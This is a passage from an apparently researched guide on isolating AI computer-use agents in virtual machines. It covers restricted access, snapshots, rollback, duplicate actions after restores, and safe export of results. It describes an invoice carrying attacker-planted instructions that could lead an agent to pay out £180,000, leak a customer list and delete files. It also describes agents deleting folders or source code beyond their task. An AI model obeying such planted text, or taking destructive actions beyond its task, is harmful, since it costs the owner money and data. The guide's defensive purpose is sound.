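With full access, the owner signs the guest's browser in to the company's email, accounting software, cloud drive and bank, and leaves its internet access unrestricted. One invoice is fake and contains instructions planted by an attacker. In the worst case, the agent sends all £180,000 to the attacker, emails out the customer list and deletes the invoice folder. The company might get some of the money back from the bank, but restoring the VM would not undo any of these actions.

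The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a similar scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change, so the organisation takes longer to notice the attack.

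With restricted access, the owner divides up the job:

- A program on the host copies the invoices into the guest, so the agent needs no email login.
- The agent has its own account in the accounting software. It can create draft bills, but it can't approve them, change a supplier's bank details or send messages.
- Rules on the host let the guest connect only to the accounting service. The guest needs no path to the AI model, because the host program handles that connection.
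- The owner reviews the drafts and pays them from another computer. The bank allows payments only to suppliers the owner has already added, up to £3,000 a day.

The agent can still enter a wrong amount, and the owner may approve it. At worst, £3,000 a day then goes to a real supplier, who will probably return it. The daily limit also means that paying £24,000 takes at least eight working days. The agent could also copy details from one supplier's invoice into another's bill, which would reveal them to the second supplier if suppliers can see their bills online. Most other mistakes stay in the drafts, where the owner can correct or delete them.

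With local copies, the agent works with a simulated mailbox, accounting program and bank. It can empty the simulated account without anyone losing money. The invoices should be invented too, because real ones could still leak if the guest has internet access.

| Set-up | Worst outcome | What the owner can undo | What gets done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Loss of £180,000, a leaked customer list and deleted files | Perhaps some of it, with help from the bank and the cloud provider | Everything, if nothing goes wrong |
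| Restricted access | Wrong payments of up to £3,000 a day to known suppliers, and some leaked invoice details | Drafts easily, payments usually, leaks not at all | Data entry, with the owner making the payments |
| Local copies | Simulated losses only | Everything | Testing only |

The copies are a sensible place to start. The owner could put ten fake invoices in a test batch and see how many the agent pays. An agent that pays none may still be vulnerable, because one that pays a quarter of such invoices has about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten.

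After that, the agent could move on to real drafts, which fits the agencies' advice to increase an agent's access gradually. The last step, giving it the bank login, is hard to justify because it would save the owner perhaps half an hour a month but give the agent access to the whole £180,000.

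## Saving, restoring and taking results out of the guest

Restricting the agent's accounts and network access protects outside services. The agent can still delete the wrong files inside the guest, but the operator can usually restore a snapshot.

### What a snapshot holds

A disk-only snapshot contains the guest's files, programs and settings. The operator restores it by booting the guest from the saved disk. A disk-and-memory snapshot also contains the guest's memory and the state of its processor and virtual devices, so the restored guest continues from the moment of the snapshot, with the same windows open. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) calls the first a volume snapshot and the second a full snapshot.

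Unlike a disk-only snapshot, a full snapshot preserves the agent's unsaved work, such as a half-typed letter. But a full snapshot of a guest with 4 GB of memory can take up to 4 GB of extra space. It also writes everything in memory to storage, which can include cryptographic keys and access tokens that programmers meant to keep off the disk, as *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains. The operator should protect snapshot files like a list of passwords and, if possible, take the snapshot before signing the guest in to anything.

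Taking a snapshot doesn't require copying the whole disk if the guest uses a copy-on-write disk, which keeps old data and changes in separate files:

1. The hypervisor stops writing to the current disk file, now called the base, and creates an empty file called an overlay.
2. When the guest changes a block (a small piece of the disk), the hypervisor writes the new version to the overlay and leaves the base alone.
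3. When the guest reads a block, the hypervisor looks in the overlay first and then in the base.
4. To restore the snapshot, the operator discards the overlay and starts a new one.

If the agent deletes a 20 GB folder, the guest mostly updates its records of which files exist. Those updates go into the overlay and the folder's contents stay in the base, so restoring is quick however much the agent deleted. But an overlay is useless without its base. After several snapshots the files form a chain, and damage to one file can ruin every later snapshot that depends on it.

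### How OS-Wizard saves and reloads a guest

OS-Wizard, the system whose click coordinates came up earlier, restores guests repeatedly so that an agent can try different actions from the same point. Liu and colleagues built it to collect training data, not to limit damage, but their published procedure is unusually complete. To save a guest, the control program does the following:

1. It pauses the guest so that nothing changes during the save.
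2. It exports the guest's memory and the state of its processor and devices to a file, *M*.
3. It shuts down QEMU and preserves the current disk, *Q*, along with every file that *Q* depends on. The pair (*Q*, *M*) is the checkpoint.
4. It creates a new overlay on top of *Q*, restarts QEMU and loads *M*, and the guest continues.

To go back, it follows a similar sequence:

1. It shuts down the guest and discards the working overlay.
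2. It creates a fresh overlay on top of *Q* and loads the matching *M*.
3. It replays the recorded actions that lead from the checkpoint to the state it wants.
4. It compares the screen with the saved screenshots during the replay. It retries a failed step up to ten times before giving up.

The restored memory and disk need to come from the same moment because the guest's memory includes records of where files are on the disk. If the program loaded memory from 10:00 with a disk from 11:00, those records would be out of date, and the guest could overwrite data that had moved since 10:00.

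The display also caused trouble because QEMU's QXL graphics device did not restore reliably. Liu and colleagues removed the virtual graphics card and ran the display as a program in the guest's memory, which the snapshot includes. Operators who plan to rely on full snapshots should test restoring one before the agent starts work.

Because the program can recreate states by replaying actions, it needs to save only the most useful ones, roughly a fifth of the candidates. These checkpoints shortened the average replay only slightly, from 15.7 actions to 14.2. Running long sequences without interruption brought it down to 2.7.

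Replay is also poorly suited to ordinary office work. It does little harm in scientific software, but replaying a click on Send may send the message again. After an accident, it is safer to restore the checkpoint without replaying anything, then decide what to do next.

### A base snapshot with set-up scripts

*OSWorld* restores a shared snapshot and then runs set-up commands, instead of storing a full snapshot for each of its 302 different starting states. At 4 GB of memory each, those snapshots would take up about 1.2 terabytes, much of it unnecessary information about the virtual hardware, according to Xie and colleagues. Writing the set-up for one task took about an hour.

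This arrangement also suits a recurring office job like the expense claims. The employee could keep one clean guest and a short script that copies in the new receipts. The script is easy to read and change, and the employee can install updates on the clean guest without rebuilding everything else.

### Forking a live desktop with TClone

A clean guest is less useful when the job depends on a dozen open windows. TClone, which Huang and colleagues presented in May 2026, copies a running desktop so that an agent can work on the copy. The person's desktop runs in a container, and TClone creates a second one, called a fork or branch, roughly like this:

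1. It briefly freezes the original container and records its running programs, open files and other details.
2. It rebuilds the same programs in a new container, with a separate display, mouse pointer and clipboard.
3. It lets both containers share memory and file data. When a program in one of them changes something, the kernel gives that container a private copy.
4. It closes connections to outside servers in the new container, because a server can't safely treat two copies as the same client. The agent's programs must connect again.
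5. It lets the original continue and writes a permanent copy of the saved state to disk in the background.

The agent can then work in the branch or create more branches to compare several approaches. TClone can roll a failed branch back to an earlier version or discard it without affecting the others. It can also commit a successful branch, making it part of the person's desktop. The simplest commit replaces the desktop with the chosen branch. If the person has kept working in the meantime, TClone can merge the files instead, and can require human approval for conflicts and sensitive locations.

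Huang and colleagues tested TClone with one agent on the GTA benchmark and another on OSWorld. They report more than 600 tasks in total, although the 229 and 369 they list add up to 598. They compared TClone with KVM and with CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running Linux programs.

| What they timed | Compared with KVM | Compared with CRIU |
|---|---|---|
| Forking the desktop | Up to 4.9 times faster | Up to 3.4 times faster |
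| Completing a whole task | Up to 1.9 times faster | Up to 1.5 times faster |

A task that took ten minutes with KVM would take just over five minutes in the best case. The two KVM figures are consistent if copying took about 60% of the time on that task. With 16 copies running at once, TClone took about 10 seconds to create them and used about 9 GB of memory, while CRIU took over 50 seconds and used about 14 GB.

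TClone gives up some isolation by using containers. A program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel could escape its branch and reach the person's own desktop and the saved versions. TClone also modifies that kernel, which adds code that has to be correct. To reduce the risk, it limits each branch to the files and system calls that a person needed when using the same applications. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these limits don't suit jobs such as installing software, which need broader access.

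Huang and colleagues tested TClone's speed and memory use, but not how much damage its branches prevented. TClone seems most useful for an agent that makes ordinary mistakes on a complicated desktop, and less useful for one that might attack the kernel. It doesn't roll back emails or payments, so they suggest restricting a branch's network access or requiring approval before it contacts outside services.

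### An accident and a restore

Suppose an office manager takes a full snapshot at 9:00. She asks an agent to tidy a project folder, write a summary and email a supplier about a new delivery address. The agent deletes the Contracts folder at 9:10, turns off automatic saving in the word processor at 9:15 and emails the supplier at 9:20. It finishes the summary at 9:30. At 9:40 the manager notices that the contracts are missing and restores the snapshot.

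| What the agent changed | After the restore |
|---|---|
| Deleted the Contracts folder | The folder is back |
| Turned off automatic saving | Automatic saving is on again, unless the setting is part of an online account |
| Emailed the supplier | The supplier still has the email |
| Wrote the summary | The summary is gone, unless someone copied it out first |

The agent's conversation with the model is stored in the host program, so restoring the guest doesn't change it. If the manager keeps the conversation, it still records that the agent wrote the summary, and the agent may tell her the file is ready. If she also returns the conversation to 9:00, it no longer includes the email, and the agent will probably write to the supplier again. The second email could give different details, because the model writes it from scratch.

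Mismatches like this are common in systems that save files and conversations separately. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. With Hermes and Cline, which checkpoint the agent's project files, the restored state mixed parts from different moments in 489 of 694 runs (about 70%). This never happened in 347 runs with E2B, whose snapshots cover the sandbox's files and memory together.

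The E2B result is good evidence for full snapshots, but these snapshots cover only what is inside the sandbox. Keeping the agent loop on the host protects its logs from the guest but leaves the conversation out of the snapshot. The host program should therefore save a copy of the conversation with each snapshot, and keep its log of outside actions separate so that a restore never erases the log.

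### Repeated messages and payments

Banks and other services often use reference numbers to catch accidental duplicate requests. If a payment program loses its connection and tries again with the same number, the bank recognises the request and doesn't pay twice.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why duplicate checks work badly when a language model is restored to an earlier state. An ordinary program can repeat its payment request exactly, but a restored model writes a new one, often with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicates. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did.

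The test was small, and it isn't surprising that the agent repeated the irreversible action, because the researchers had restored it to a point just before that action. It is more worrying that the bank's duplicate check never helped. Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated actions and related problems from 12 agent frameworks, including one in which emails were sent again. An agent that clicks through websites probably has the same problem.

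Recording each action helps, but a crash can still occur between the action and the record. Wu, Li and colleagues tested both recording before the action and recording after it in 96 workflows, causing a failure between the two steps. They counted a workflow as failed if the restored agent repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that hadn't.

| Outside action | Workflows | Failed when the agent acted first | Failed when it recorded first |
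|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These rates apply only when a failure happens at the worst moment. Of the 1,735 ordinary runs, 40 (2.3%) had outside effects that the restored agent had no record of. Most of those tasks made little use of outside services, though, so the rate for office work could be higher.

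Paying an invoice before recording the payment risks paying it twice, while recording it first risks never paying it. Recording first seems better because an unpaid supplier will send a reminder, whereas one paid twice may say nothing.

A more dependable solution is for the host program to create the reference number, save it on the host before making the request, and reuse it after any restore. This works only if the service accepts such numbers. Zheng and colleagues instead propose a system that logs irreversible actions and has a second model compare each new request with the log. If the agent requests the same payment again, the system returns the saved reply without paying again. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. They had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

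Operators can't count on their tools to handle any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

Before restarting the agent, the office manager should read the host's log from 9:00 onwards and check each outside action with the service concerned. She can then remove the email to the supplier from the job. This is safer than telling the agent not to resend it, because the agent may lose that instruction during a long job, as Yue's did. She could also sign the guest out of the email account until the agent needs it.

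### Missing updates and reused random numbers

*When Virtual is Harder than Real* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2005) warns that restoring an old snapshot can remove security updates, bring back malware that someone had cleaned up, and re-enable accounts and passwords that an administrator had disabled. A snapshot may also retain data that a user deliberately deleted, such as a medical document.

A less obvious danger is that each restore of a full snapshot may make a browser reuse a random number it prepared before the snapshot. The browser uses such numbers as secrets when it opens encrypted connections, so nobody else should be able to guess them.

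Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this happened in real software. Firefox on Windows and Ubuntu sent the same secret to two different websites in every trial unless the mouse moved enough beforehand. Chrome on Ubuntu did so too if it had visited an encrypted site before the snapshot. Reusing a secret this way can expose the user's private traffic. Ristenpart and Yilek didn't test disk-only snapshots, but thought these particular flaws would probably not occur with them, because the guest has to restart its programs.

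The browsers they tested are long out of date, but the problem wasn't limited to browsers. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases where Linux's own random number generator produced identical output each time a guest resumed from the same snapshot.

In 2022 Donenfeld described a partial remedy, a new driver in Linux 5.18 that lets the guest respond as soon as the hypervisor reports a restore. At the time, QEMU users had to enable the matching virtual device by hand, so it is worth checking that a guest has it.

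A disk-only base snapshot seems the better choice for a guest that the operator will reuse for months. The operator can periodically boot it, install updates and save a new base. A full snapshot is more useful for recovering within a single job, when the snapshot is only an hour or two old. In either case, the operator should install any missing updates before the agent opens a webpage.

### Getting results out of the guest

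Restoring the guest at 9:40 undid the agent's mistakes, but the office manager also lost the summary. In *Virtualization Aware File Systems*, Pfaff, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2006) criticized virtual disks for forcing "all-or-nothing whole system rollback". Nagashima therefore tells users to review and export the results they need before replacing a VM.

Exported files may be harmful. A spreadsheet may contain a macro (a small program inside the document) that runs when someone opens it on the host, and a software project may include a script that deletes files. More often, an exported file will just be wrong. KVM-Agent quarantines retrieved files on the host, but Nagashima warns that exported code still needs scrutiny.

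A careful export could work like this:

1. The host program copies out only the files that the job should have produced. For the summary, that is one document.
2. It puts them in a quarantine folder on the host, where no program opens or runs them automatically. The folder should not synchronise with a cloud drive.
3. The user compares the files with the originals, and opens anything suspicious in another disposable guest.
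4. The user moves the approved files to their final location and keeps the originals for a while.

Version-control programs such as Git make the comparison much easier for code and other plain text, because they store earlier versions and show which lines changed. If the agent was asked to correct one date but also deleted forty lines, a reviewer will quickly notice. This works less well for spreadsheets and images, where a small edit can change much of the file's underlying data. The main copy of the project should also be outside the guest, so that the agent can't alter its history.

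Some coding agents make their own Git-based checkpoints, which are convenient but incomplete. Hermes, for example, leaves out files larger than 10 MB, such as large videos, and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project.

### Side effects that nobody asked about

Reviewing only the expected files can miss damage elsewhere. If the office manager looks only at the summary, she may not notice that the Contracts folder is gone. *OSWorld*'s scoring scripts have the same weakness. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts do little to check for unnecessary damage, and say they didn't find an efficient way to detect "latent side effects".

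Reviewing an agent's changes is hard because a computer also changes constantly on its own. Browsers update their caches and programs write logs, so a complete list of changes may have thousands of harmless entries. The list also doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular file deleted.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of every file each command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to an earlier snapshot before the user commits the changes, which leaves the user a shorter list to review. In each of the paper's 11 test tasks, a routine command, such as cleaning up temporary build files, also did something destructive, such as deleting source code. Without YoloFS, no agent reliably prevented the damage. In the harder cases, the command gave little indication of what it would do.

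For a VM, the operator can do something similar by comparing the files on the current disk with those in the snapshot. This is safest in a second, disposable guest, because an attacker may control the first one. The comparison should cover all the user's documents, not just the folder the agent was working in, and a missing folder should be easy to spot.

A list of file changes also helps the manager choose what to keep. She could copy the new summary from the current disk, restore the 9:00 snapshot and put the summary back. This is a manual version of TClone's selective commit, and it would let her keep both the contracts and the summary.

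### Why backups are still necessary

Nagashima requires backups and version control in addition to the VM, even though KVM-Agent's guests are replaceable. Snapshots are often stored on the same physical disk as the guest, so a disk failure can destroy both. PocketOS's cloud backups had a similar weakness.

A snapshot of the guest also doesn't protect originals on the host. Suppose an agent swaps two columns in a customer spreadsheet on Monday, and the user exports the new version over the original on the host. Monday's snapshot may contain the original version, but if nobody notices the mistake until Friday, the operator has probably deleted the guest and its snapshots by then. A backup from the previous weekend still has the correct spreadsheet, and the user can restore that one file without losing the rest of the week's work.

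The backup must be somewhere the agent can't reach, and its login must not be stored in the guest. It should also cover a longer period than people usually take to notice a mistake. The spreadsheet could have been recovered from a month of backups but not from three days of them.
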